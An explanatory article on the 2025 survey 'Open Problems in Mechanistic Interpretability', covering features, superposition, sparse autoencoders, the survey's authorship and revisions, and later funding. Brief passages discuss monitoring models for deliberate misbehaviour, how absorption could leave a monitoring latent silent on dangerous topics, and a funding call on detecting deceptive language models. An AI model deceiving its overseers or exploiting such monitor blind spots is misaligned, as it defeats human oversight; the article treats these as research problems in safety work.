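# Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability: the 2025 survey by 29 researchers

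## What mechanistic interpretability is

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The field exists because developers don't write those computations themselves. They choose a language model's architecture, training data and training procedure, and the model learns from the data how to translate or write code. In January 2025, 29 researchers published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey of what the field could not yet do. The survey starts from the observation that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces.

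*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* also defines what it means to understand a network. A person understands how a network makes decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one. A convincing diagram isn't enough if it doesn't help anyone predict or change anything. The definition is still lenient in one way, because someone who can control a single behaviour through a single known mechanism meets it, even if the rest of the network remains opaque.

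A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers, carried out in layers. Each neuron in a layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit the data, after which the weights stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the neurons produce for a particular input, so they change from one input to the next. Researchers treat the activations of a layer as a vector, so a layer of 512 neurons gives a point in a space of 512 dimensions.

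Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. Each layer adds to these vectors through attention heads, which carry information from one token's vector to another's, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of ordinary neurons that work on each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream, and the model converts its final state into a score for every possible next token. Anyone who has the weights can read every number in this process, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

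### A network that adds by rotation

Sharkey and colleagues use modular addition to show how different a network's method can be from a person's. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 plus 20 makes 7. A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer nearly all of the others correctly, and the researchers then studied its weights to work out its method.

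The network adds the numbers using trigonometry. It places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa* and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. Here *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and the network uses five values of *k* at once: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two inputs using the identity cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and the matching identity for sine. In effect, the network turns the circle by *wa* and then by *wb*. The sum wraps around at 113 automatically, because adding 113 to a number leads back to the same point on the circle. The network then turns back by *wc* for each candidate answer *c*, which gives cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*). This value reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the right answer. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would still score about 0.998. Adding the five waves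 widens the gap, because they all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Writing a function as a sum of waves like this is called a Fourier transform.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network's performance fell to chance, and when they removed the other 95 per cent of frequencies, it improved slightly. They also replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, and the error on unseen pairs went down. The account meets the survey's definition of understanding about as fully as anything in the field, but it covers a network with only one layer and fewer than 13,000 possible inputs. It also doesn't settle how networks in general add. Researchers who changed the training settings got different circuits for the same task, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular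 Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts.

### Features and directions

Researchers can sometimes interpret a larger network by studying what makes each neuron respond, but this often fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* describes one such neuron, called polysemantic, in an image model. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads have the same problem and that whole layers are too coarse a unit to help.

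So researchers look for features instead of neurons. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". No one has a satisfactory formal definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". It could be any property that people understand, but that would exclude a chemical structure that a protein model had learned but no chemist had noticed. Or it could be a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They used this last definition, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts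 a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with it, but they do not specify the structure's shape.

The most influential guess about how networks represent concepts is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, that the length of the activation vector along that direction gives the concept's strength, and that a network combines concepts by adding their vectors. In word vectors, for example, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". One reason to expect linear representations is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums, so a neuron can pick out a direction in one step. Elhage and colleagues argue that a nonlinear code would take several layers to read.

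Even the classic illustration works less consistently than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75 per cent on analogy tests of this kind but under 30 per cent on a larger collection.

The hypothesis has a weak form, that some concepts are directions, and a strong form, that all of them are. Sharkey and colleagues already reported that the strong form was false for some models, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it almost certainly false for transformer language models. The counterexamples that Lee and colleagues collect include a recurrent network that stores the position of a token in concentric shells and two language models that represent the days of the week as points around a circle. The circle is a less clear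 case. It refutes the older assumption that each feature occupies a single dimension, but a defender can widen "feature" to include a whole plane and keep the rest of the hypothesis.

The weak form has the opposite problem of being very hard to refute. One good example makes it true, but doesn't show whether the same holds for other concepts or models. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, the place in the network, the definition of the concept and the test data when they state the claim. Much of the field instead assumes linearity in order to use methods that need it.

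### More features than dimensions

If features are directions, a layer with 512 neurons has 512 dimensions and can fit at most 512 features at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly, which works as long as only a few features are active at once.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small networks. They gave a network five features of unequal importance to store in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent absence, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

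The pentagon also shows the drawback of this arrangement. Its neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is active with strength 1, reading along a neighbour's direction gives about 0.31 when the true value is 0. Researchers call this interference. The two far corners give negative readings, which a ReLU sets to zero. Subtracting a little before the ReLU removes the 0.31 as well, but this also shrinks the true signal. If two neighbours are active together, their errors add up and the readings become less reliable, so the method depends on features rarely being active.

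The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimensions, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a network can store exponentially many features relative to its neurons, even if it must read each one back linearly. However, only a limited number of these features can be active at once. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single linear readout needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number of active features.

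Superposition would explain the cat-and-car neuron, because if there are more features than neurons, every neuron has to represent several. But a neuron can also respond to several features without superposition. If two features are represented by two neurons, and the feature directions are turned 45 degrees away from the neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions, not by how neurons behave. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

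### Probes, patching, steering and circuits

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations. In one well-known case, a small transformer learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes trained to classify pieces as "black" or "white" from its activations were 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "mine" and "yours" were 99 per cent accurate, according to Lee and colleagues. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong concept. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

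Activation patching addresses that gap by changing the computation. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A researcher runs the model again on a sentence about Italy and copies one activation from that run into the run about France. If the answer changes to "Rome", the model used information about the country carried by the copied activation.

In steering, researchers add a chosen vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. Researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they strengthened it, the model wrote more about the bridge. They found the direction with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions.

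A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a particular task. The search for circuits took shape in 2020, when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms. The standard example in language models is a circuit that continues a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", some attention heads look for an earlier "A" while others attend to the token that came after it, and the model predicts "B". Researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by whether it reproduces the full model's performance on the task.

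### What counts as mechanistic

Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability research into three threads. The first aims to build models that are interpretable by design, such as decision trees, where a person can follow each branch. The second explains single decisions, for instance by marking the pixels that led a classifier to label a photograph "dog". The third, mechanistic interpretability, studies how a model solves a whole class of problems. It relies on the idea that networks generalise because they reuse the same computation across many inputs. The modular-addition network, for example, uses one procedure for every pair of numbers, which an explanation of a single sum would not have revealed.

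Other researchers use "mechanistic" differently, and some doubt that it has a settled meaning. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four uses. In the strictest, research is mechanistic if it identifies causal mechanisms inside the network that lead from input to output. A looser use covers any study of a model's internals. The other two are cultural and refer either to the work of one community or to interpretability research as a whole.

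Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" at OpenAI, while working on image models, to distinguish the study of circuits from the dominant methods of the time, which highlighted important pixels. When his line of research moved to language models around 2021, specialists in natural language processing had already been training probes and analysing neurons for years. Many of the newcomers had joined the field because they were concerned about the dangers of AI, and they mostly published on blogs and forums. The older community complained that they were reinventing its tools. The boundary of what counted as mechanistic could be quite arbitrary. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a popular 2022 guide that included activation patching but excluded the paper it credited with the technique.

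The disagreement affects how one judges the field's success. Sharkey and colleagues include probes among its methods. Barez and colleagues require mechanistic work to study a model's internals and to establish cause and effect by intervening, so for them an ordinary probe does not qualify until someone has tested the direction it found by intervening on it. When a plain probe outperforms a more elaborate method, the result is a success for mechanistic interpretability under the survey's definition but for a competing approach under the stricter one.

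## How the survey was commissioned, written and revised

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, paid for the survey and gave feedback at several stages. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, put together the contributions for Schmidt Sciences. Lee Sharkey of Apollo managed the project, did much of the planning, writing and editing, and combined the other authors' perspectives where necessary. His colleague Bilal Chughtai did much of the framing and editing of the final manuscript and made the figures. All 29 authors helped write and edit sections and commented on drafts.

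Six of the 29 researchers worked at Apollo. Five worked at frontier AI companies, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind, though Jeff Wu contributed before he joined Anthropic. Nine were at universities, including three at MIT and two at Northeastern. The other nine came from smaller organisations and start-ups, such as EleutherAI, FAR AI, METR and Goodfire. Nobody listed OpenAI as an employer, although Wu and William Saunders had co-written a 2023 OpenAI paper on explaining neurons automatically.

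Many of these people were assessing methods they had helped to develop. Sharkey had worked on sparse dictionaries since 2022, Jack Lindsey had developed a variant of them at Anthropic, and Arthur Conmy had automated part of the search for circuits. They knew the methods' weaknesses first-hand, but they weren't impartial judges of which problems deserved attention. Sharkey and colleagues warn that private research teams strongly influence interpretability, and that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest.

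Sharkey and colleagues included a disclaimer in the preprint saying that the text was Apollo's synthesis of the authors' views and did not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author or institution. So it would be a mistake to attribute a particular sentence to, say, Neel Nanda or Max Tegmark because his name is on the title page. The disclaimer proved useful because some of the authors later disagreed in public about what the field should aim for. In the survey's conclusion, Sharkey and colleagues avoid choosing between scientific and engineering goals. They predict that progress will probably be fastest if the field pursues both together, which people on either side could accept.

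### Earlier lists and reviews

The survey followed earlier attempts to list the field's remaining work. Nanda published a list of concrete open problems in 2022. A 2023 review by Räuker and colleagues, including Stephen Casper, who also co-wrote the 2025 survey, was more critical. Sharkey and colleagues cite it for the judgement that interpretability research had produced few tools that anyone used to make leading AI systems safer.

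The journal version lists nine recent reviews of the field and related topics, seven of them from 2024. In one of those seven, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) had already called for clearer concepts, common standards and techniques that could handle complex models, and the survey repeats all three requests.

Sharkey and colleagues described their review as more "forward-looking". They wanted to discuss which directions the field would benefit most from prioritising, as well as where research stood. The journal version ends with an appendix of open questions, which range from the fairly specific ("Can we get mechanistic anomaly detection to work?") to the very broad, such as what the field's goals are. The appendix doesn't rank the questions or estimate their difficulty, so students and funders can use it to see what is unsolved, but it gives them much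 less help in deciding where to begin.

The main text comes closer to setting priorities when discussing applications. The authors argue that most of machine learning already works on changing what AI systems do, whereas interpretability is perhaps the only area that tries to understand the mechanisms behind their behaviour. They conclude that interpretability researchers may do the most good by looking for unsafe reasoning inside models, debugging unexpected behaviour and monitoring systems in use.

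### How the survey divides the field

The body of the survey has three parts, which in the journal version run to 18 pages on methods and theory, eight on applications, and three on social and philosophical questions. The last part covers regulation, the risk that companies will misuse interpretability results, and the unsettled question of how to judge success. The proportions reflect the authors' view that most applications need better methods first.

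Within methods, the main division is between reverse engineering and concept-based interpretability. Reverse engineering starts from the network and has three steps:

1. Decomposition divides the network into simpler parts.
2. Description produces a hypothesis about what each part does, including what makes it active and what effect it has on later parts.
3. Validation tests whether the hypothesis predicts the network's behaviour.

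If a test fails, the researcher has to revise the description or divide the network differently. In the modular-addition network, the parts were a few frequencies, the description was the turning circle, and the test was to remove frequencies. In a large language model, researchers are often stuck at the first step, dividing the network into parts, because they don't know what would be equivalent to those frequencies.

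Concept-based interpretability starts from an idea people already have. A researcher who wants to know how a model represents dishonesty collects examples of honest and dishonest text, then looks for a part of the network that distinguishes them. This is usually less work than reverse engineering, and it addresses a question someone has asked. But researchers can only find concepts they have thought of and can define well enough to label.

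Sharkey and colleagues argue that reverse engineering is necessary because networks often rely on features other than the ones people use. Image models depend more on texture than people do, so they may recognise an elephant by its hide rather than its shape. They have also identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A researcher who looked only for representations of fins and scales would have missed this. Sharkey and colleagues also point out that a language model 1 per cent the size of GPT-3 predicts the next token better than people can. This is weaker evidence, since a difference in skill doesn't by itself prove a difference in method.

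Researchers often mix the two approaches. When they search for a circuit, they first choose a task in human terms, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, then look for the parts of the network that perform it. The survey treats this procedure as a case study, partly because the chosen task may not match any division inside the network.

### The four axes

The part on applications begins with five practical goals: monitoring models for dangerous reasoning, controlling their behaviour, predicting what they will do, improving how they train and run, and extracting knowledge they have learned. Sharkey and colleagues then describe four axes along which the requirements of these goals differ. The table gives an easier and a harder case for each axis.

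| Axis | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition against description | Flagging an answer that a model reached by an unusual mechanism, which requires a reliable decomposition but little description | Establishing that no mechanism would make a model deliberately misbehave, which requires substantial progress on both |
| How much of the network | Examining the components that are active on worrying inputs | Listing every component to confirm that none concerns, for example, biological weapons |
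| How wide a range of tasks | Watching for a single kind of behaviour | Proving mathematically that a model has some property on every input in a given range |
| After or during training | Steering a finished model | Predicting when a new capability will appear as a model learns |

The first axis is the least intuitive, because it seems odd to use part of a network without knowing what it does. Suppose a model has always answered a certain type of question with one set of mechanisms, but on a new input it gives a similar answer with a different set. A monitor could flag the change without any description of either set. Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection. It requires telling mechanisms apart, and Sharkey and colleagues note that sparse dictionaries don't provide a way to do this, since they identify patterns of activations, not the mechanisms that act on them.

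The axes are useful for judging claims of progress. Better automatic descriptions of components, for instance, may do little for someone who is working with the wrong components. However, the axes have no units, so the authors can say that a goal needs "substantial progress" in decomposition, but not how accurate a decomposition would have to be before an engineer could rely on it.

### Peer review and the journal version

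The revised survey appeared in September 2025 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), an online journal that focuses on whether a paper's claims are technically correct. According to TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the journal wants surveys that draw new connections between pieces of work, highlight trends or suggest open problems. Three reviewers assess a submission without seeing the authors' names, and the authors may revise it repeatedly during the discussion. The reviewers could probably tell who had written this survey, because the preprint had been public since January with 29 well-known names on it. TMLR permits public preprints as long as reviewers don't go looking for the authors.

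TMLR publishes its reviews and revision histories on the website OpenReview. Comparing the preprint with the journal version shows what changed, but not which changes the reviewers requested.

The most important addition is a paragraph in which Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field may never achieve complete reverse engineering, because very large networks may be too hard to understand. Even if researchers found the right way to divide a network, the resulting parts could be too complex or too numerous to be of much use. The authors compare this with a debate in computational neuroscience, where similar worries have led some researchers to study how a neural system learns instead of the mechanisms it ends up with. That approach is attractive because a short learning rule can produce a complex system.

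The conclusion changed in the same direction. The journal version adds the words "if they can be achieved" where it mentions the many ambitious goals the field has yet to reach.

The concession in the new paragraph puts the strongest safety guarantees in doubt but mostly doesn't affect more modest uses. A developer doesn't need to understand the whole network to get a warning when a model shows one kind of dangerous behaviour, but ruling out every dangerous mechanism requires that understanding, or at least a complete list of the network's parts.

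Sharkey and colleagues also call on the field to explore "very different approaches" that avoid many of the problems of sparse dictionary learning. One of their examples is to decompose a network's parameters (its weights), whereas most current methods decompose its activations. They cite a 2025 paper for this, and three of its five authors, Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq and Stefan Heimersheim, also helped write the survey. The advice may still be right, but some of the people giving it were recommending their own research programme.

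Some of the revisions were updates, such as a reference to a circuit-tracing method that Anthropic published in March 2025, two months after the preprint. The survey authors Lindsey and Joshua Batson had helped to develop it. A new figure summarises the main sections, and a long overview table lists examples and the main weaknesses of each method. According to the table, networks designed to be easy to decompose have tended to perform worse, and features can still overlap inside them.

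The journal version also has more on attribution methods, which estimate how much each input or internal component contributed to a result. Many of them measure importance by the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if one value changed very slightly. The estimate can be poor when the real change is large, because the output may not keep changing at the same rate.

Attribution is also difficult because inputs can matter jointly. For example, a component might become active only when both "New" and "York" are present. Removing either word switches it off, so a test that removes one word at a time gives each word full credit, and the credits add up to twice the effect. The journal version cites several methods that assign importance to such combinations, including some for networks that process graphs and models that compare texts. It also cites evidence that certain gradient-based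 methods produce attributions that do not depend on the model. Sharkey and colleagues still count efficient and accurate attribution among the open problems.

The disclaimer no longer appears on the title page, in the body or in the acknowledgements of the journal version, although the authors still thank Schmidt Sciences for its funding and feedback. They give no reason for the omission. The disclaimer named Apollo and Schmidt Sciences, which would have undermined anonymous review, but the authors could have restored it after acceptance, when they added their names. Without it, a reader who sees only the journal version could easily take the survey for a joint statement that all 29 authors endorsed line by line.

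### Schmidt Sciences' later funding

Neither version states why Schmidt Sciences wanted the survey. A funder could use a list of unsolved problems to choose what to fund, and in 2026 Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for a pilot programme in interpretability. It offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project, for one to three years, and said that signs of meaningful progress might lead to a much larger investment. The call did not mention the survey, so any influence has to be inferred from the call's content.

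Schmidt Sciences asked for interpretability tools that outperform baselines with no access to a model's weights, and it welcomed negative results showing that ordinary fine-tuning consistently does better than steering methods inspired by interpretability. This somewhat resembles the survey, in which Sharkey and colleagues had urged researchers to compare their methods fairly with alternatives. But Räuker and colleagues had made a similar point two years before the preprint, and Schmidt Sciences could have taken the idea from many places.

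The call was also much narrower than the survey. It covered only deceptive behaviour in language models, which Schmidt Sciences defined as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. Applicants could propose ways to detect such behaviour, ways to steer models out of it, or applications of either. Detection and steering correspond to the first two of the survey's five goals, monitoring and control. Work on the other three (forecasting how models generalise, improving their reasoning and extracting scientific knowledge from them) was out of scope unless it also addressed deception.

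Schmidt Sciences may still have been interested in some of what it left out. In a separate 2026 programme on trustworthy AI, it offered up to $5 million per project and based the call on its own research agenda. The agenda's first stated aim was to characterise and forecast misalignment in frontier systems.

Schmidt Sciences was stricter about sparse autoencoders in its interpretability call. It would not fund research on better training objectives for them unless applicants also measured the effect on monitoring or steering. Months earlier, in the journal version, Sharkey and colleagues had described sparse dictionary learning as the most popular family of unsupervised methods for decomposing a network.

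## Whether sparse dictionaries capture what a network represents

Sparse dictionary learning became popular because of superposition. Older methods such as principal component analysis return at most one direction per dimension, whereas a sparse dictionary can hold many more and represents each activation with only a few of them. Sharkey and colleagues treated it as a leading way to divide a network into parts, but also listed eight limitations. Later work has eased some of these and made others look worse. It has also drawn attention to a problem they didn't list, that two runs on the same data often produce different dictionaries.

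### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most common kind of sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder. Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text, record its activations at one layer, and train a small network to reproduce each activation vector *x*. The encoder converts *x* into a long list of numbers *z*, with one number for each latent. The decoder converts the list back into an approximation of the original, *x̂*:

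*z* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

For each latent, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the activations using one row of *E*, and the ReLU sets the latent to zero if the result is negative. The columns of *D* are directions of length 1, which make up the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by the strength of its latent and adds up the results. *b* and *c* are learned offsets.

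Training reduces a loss that adds the reconstruction error to a sparsity penalty:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers would rather limit the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient for training, so they penalise the sum of the latents' strengths instead.

Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, in directions 120 degrees apart, and an autoencoder has found exactly these directions. It uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, with zero offsets. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the encoder computes (1, −½, −½). The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving (1, 0, 0), which reconstructs the activation exactly. If the first and second features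 are both active at strength 1, the first two latents each receive 1 from their own feature and −½ from the other. The encoder returns (½, ½, 0), and the decoder produces half the original vector. The original has length 1, so the squared error is ¼.

The dictionary in this example is correct, and the error comes from the encoder. The values (1, 1, 0) would give a perfect reconstruction, but an encoder with a single ReLU layer cannot return the right strengths for every feature on its own and every pair, whatever its weights. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, list the simple encoder as one reason it is hard to know when autoencoders give consistent results.

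The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate a feature's strength, even when it could recover the feature exactly. With λ at 0.2 and one feature active at strength 1, the loss for an output of *z* is (1 − *z*)² + 0.2*z*, which is lowest at *z* = 0.9. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) addressed this shrinkage by giving the encoder two paths. One path selects the active latents and the other estimates their strengths, and the penalty applies only to the first. The gated version typically needed half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

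Other designs control sparsity differently. TopK autoencoders keep the *k* largest latents and set the rest to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty. BatchTopK autoencoders apply the limit across a batch of inputs, so one input can use more latents than another. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each latent.

Transcoders and crosscoders change what the small network is trained to predict. A transcoder takes the activations of one layer and predicts those of the next, so its latents describe a step in the computation. A crosscoder can read and reconstruct the activations of several layers at once, which lets a single latent represent a feature that persists through much of the network.

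### Reconstruction error and cost

The survey's first criticism is that sparse dictionaries lose too much information. Researchers measure the loss by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model predicts text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports this test for a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. With the reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

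The same dictionary scored 98.2 per cent on an older measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream ruins a model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. The 10 per cent figure is more informative. It can sound worse than it is, because developers use most of their compute for the last small improvements in prediction, but those improvements are also much of what separates a frontier model from its predecessors.

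Sharkey and colleagues also reported that GPT-2 small lost 10 per cent of its performance with autoencoders trained on task-specific text, and 40 per cent with autoencoders trained on general text. These figures came from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), which studied a single task. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". The figures therefore measure how well GPT-2 small told two names apart rather than its general ability. Makelov and colleagues also built dictionaries from labelled examples, and these approximated the same activations very well. So a dictionary of directions could hold the information the task required, but unsupervised training had not found one as good.

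A larger dictionary usually reduces the reconstruction error, but at some point this stops being useful. As Gao and colleagues note, an autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct every possible activation by giving each its own latent, without explaining any of them. They also fit their data better by assuming that some error would remain however many latents they added. Part of the remaining error may be noise, but Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a linear function of the original activation can predict much of the error, so autoencoders are probably missing something systematic.

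Newer designs reconstruct activations better. Nelson and colleagues, for example, report a lower error than standard TopK autoencoders. This partly weakens the criticism that sparse dictionaries reconstruct activations poorly. But low reconstruction error is also weaker evidence than it once seemed that a dictionary captures what a network represents, because dictionaries built partly from random directions also reconstruct activations quite well.

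The second criticism is that sparse autoencoders take a lot of computing resources, since researchers need a separate one for every layer they want to interpret. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 latents for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and a 2,304-dimensional residual stream. An encoder and decoder of this size have about 340 million weights, so a set for all 26 layers would have 8.8 billion, several times as many as the model itself.

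Each of these autoencoders took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so training a complete set for a small model is practical. The computation required rises steeply with dictionary size. Gao and colleagues found that the amount of text needed to finish training on GPT-4 grew roughly with the number of latents to the power 0.65. Doubling the dictionary doubles the work for each token and increases the number of tokens by more than half, roughly tripling the total computation. Larger models also needed more latents to reach the same error. Sharkey and colleagues left open whether dictionaries will come to need more or less computation relative to the models they describe, and these results don't settle it.

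### Sparsity and interpretability

The training loss has no term for interpretability, so researchers rely on sparsity and hope that a decomposition with fewer active latents will also be easier to understand. Three features with directions 120 degrees apart show how this can fail. Their directions add to zero, so the first and second features together make a vector that points opposite to the third.

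If the autoencoder has six latents, it can assign one to each feature direction and one to each opposite direction. Its encoder can double the input's dot product with each direction, subtract 1, and set negative results to zero. This autoencoder perfectly reconstructs each feature alone and each pair, using one active latent each time. The penalty for a pair is λ, whereas the correct description, with two latents at strength 1, has a penalty of 2λ. The wrong dictionary therefore has the lower loss. Half of its latents represent pairs, and the latent for the first feature switches off whenever the second feature is present. Researchers use the term "composition" for the merging of separate features into one latent.

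*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a related failure called absorption, in which a latent for words that start with L may stay off for "lion" if the dictionary also has a latent for the token "lion". The "lion" direction can include the information about the first letter, so one latent activates instead of two and the sparsity penalty falls. This would be a serious problem for a monitoring system, because a latent that seems to track a dangerous subject could stay off in exactly those cases that have their own specialised latent.

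In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones. Makelov and colleagues saw an extreme form when they trained autoencoders on their name task. The autoencoders tended to split properties with only two possible values, such as which of the two names comes first, into many latents without a clear meaning. Researchers have also trained "meta" autoencoders that break latents down into still more specific parts, so there may be no dictionary size at which the latents are the basic units.

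Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether feature splitting is a problem. Someone who wants useful categories can choose whatever level of detail suits their purpose. Splitting matters more to someone who wants a complete list of a network's components, because the list changes with the size of the dictionary.

Sparsity improves some of the measures that researchers use in place of interpretability and worsens others. Gao and colleagues found that autoencoders with fewer active latents were easier to explain by simple patterns of tokens. But within limits, autoencoders with more active latents were better at recovering known concepts, and each latent had a more focused effect on the model's output. Sharkey and colleagues suggest another target, minimum description length, which favours the dictionary that gives the shortest overall description of the activations.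 They add that perhaps no single substitute will be good enough. The criticism stands, and the example with six latents suggests that better training alone won't resolve it, because that dictionary has a lower loss than the right one.

### Curved concepts

The survey also criticizes sparse dictionaries for relying on the linear representation hypothesis, which is false in its strong form. It adds that they produce a list of separate directions and omit the arrangement of features, which often carries meaning.

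In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts that vary continuously, such as age, temperature and colour. The activations for these concepts formed smooth curves and surfaces. Colours, for example, lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. The shapes also affected the model's behaviour. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the Wednesday region to the Thursday region, the model's predictions changed gradually too.

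If a network places the days of the week on a circle, an autoencoder can represent them in more than one way. Four latents that point up, down, left and right can reproduce all seven days with at most two active at once. Seven latents, one for each day, can do it with only one active at a time. None of the four latents means anything alone, so a researcher would have to study them as a group. The seven latents are easy to label, but the labels don't show that the network places Sunday next to Monday. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders mix these solutions, dividing some stretches of a curve more finely than necessary and covering others with several redundant latents.

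Curved representations would explain several complaints about sparse dictionaries. Feature splitting could be a finer division of the same curve. Steering with one latent could fail because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that many negative results come from a mismatch between single directions and curved representations rather than from a failure of the autoencoders themselves. This defence is only partly convincing, because researchers usually label and steer latents one at a time.

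Bhalla and colleagues propose searching for groups of latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, using a statistical model that physicists developed for magnets. The search recovered known shapes and found new ones. This does address the complaint about geometry, although they warn that the search is unreliable when latents respond to a mixture of things. They regard it as the best option until someone develops a method that looks for curved structures from the start.

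### Attention heads, layers and mechanisms

Researchers first designed sparse dictionaries for features spread over the neurons of one layer. A transformer may also spread a feature over several attention heads or layers, and Sharkey and colleagues objected that the method doesn't extend easily to either case.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which predates the survey, gives a partial answer for attention. It reports sparse, faithful and interpretable reconstructions of what attention layers write into the residual stream, and describes three families of features that these layers learn. It uses the older measure of faithfulness, which takes zeroed activations as the baseline. This baseline inflates scores less here, because removing one attention layer harms a model much less than removing its whole residual stream. But a dictionary of outputs still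 doesn't explain why several heads together attended to certain tokens.

Crosscoders can represent a feature that spans several layers with a single latent. Sharkey and colleagues caution that such a latent is hard to turn into a causal explanation. A latent that describes activations in ten layers doesn't by itself show which layer computed the feature and which ones passed it on.

A more basic objection is that sparse dictionaries describe activations, whereas a network's mechanisms are in its weights. A perfect dictionary for the modular-addition network might contain the sines and cosines of the two inputs, but it would not show that the network combines them with a trigonometric identity to add the inputs as rotations around a circle. Researchers have to work out such steps separately, which can take a lot of labour or computing power and may give results that hold only for the data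 they used.

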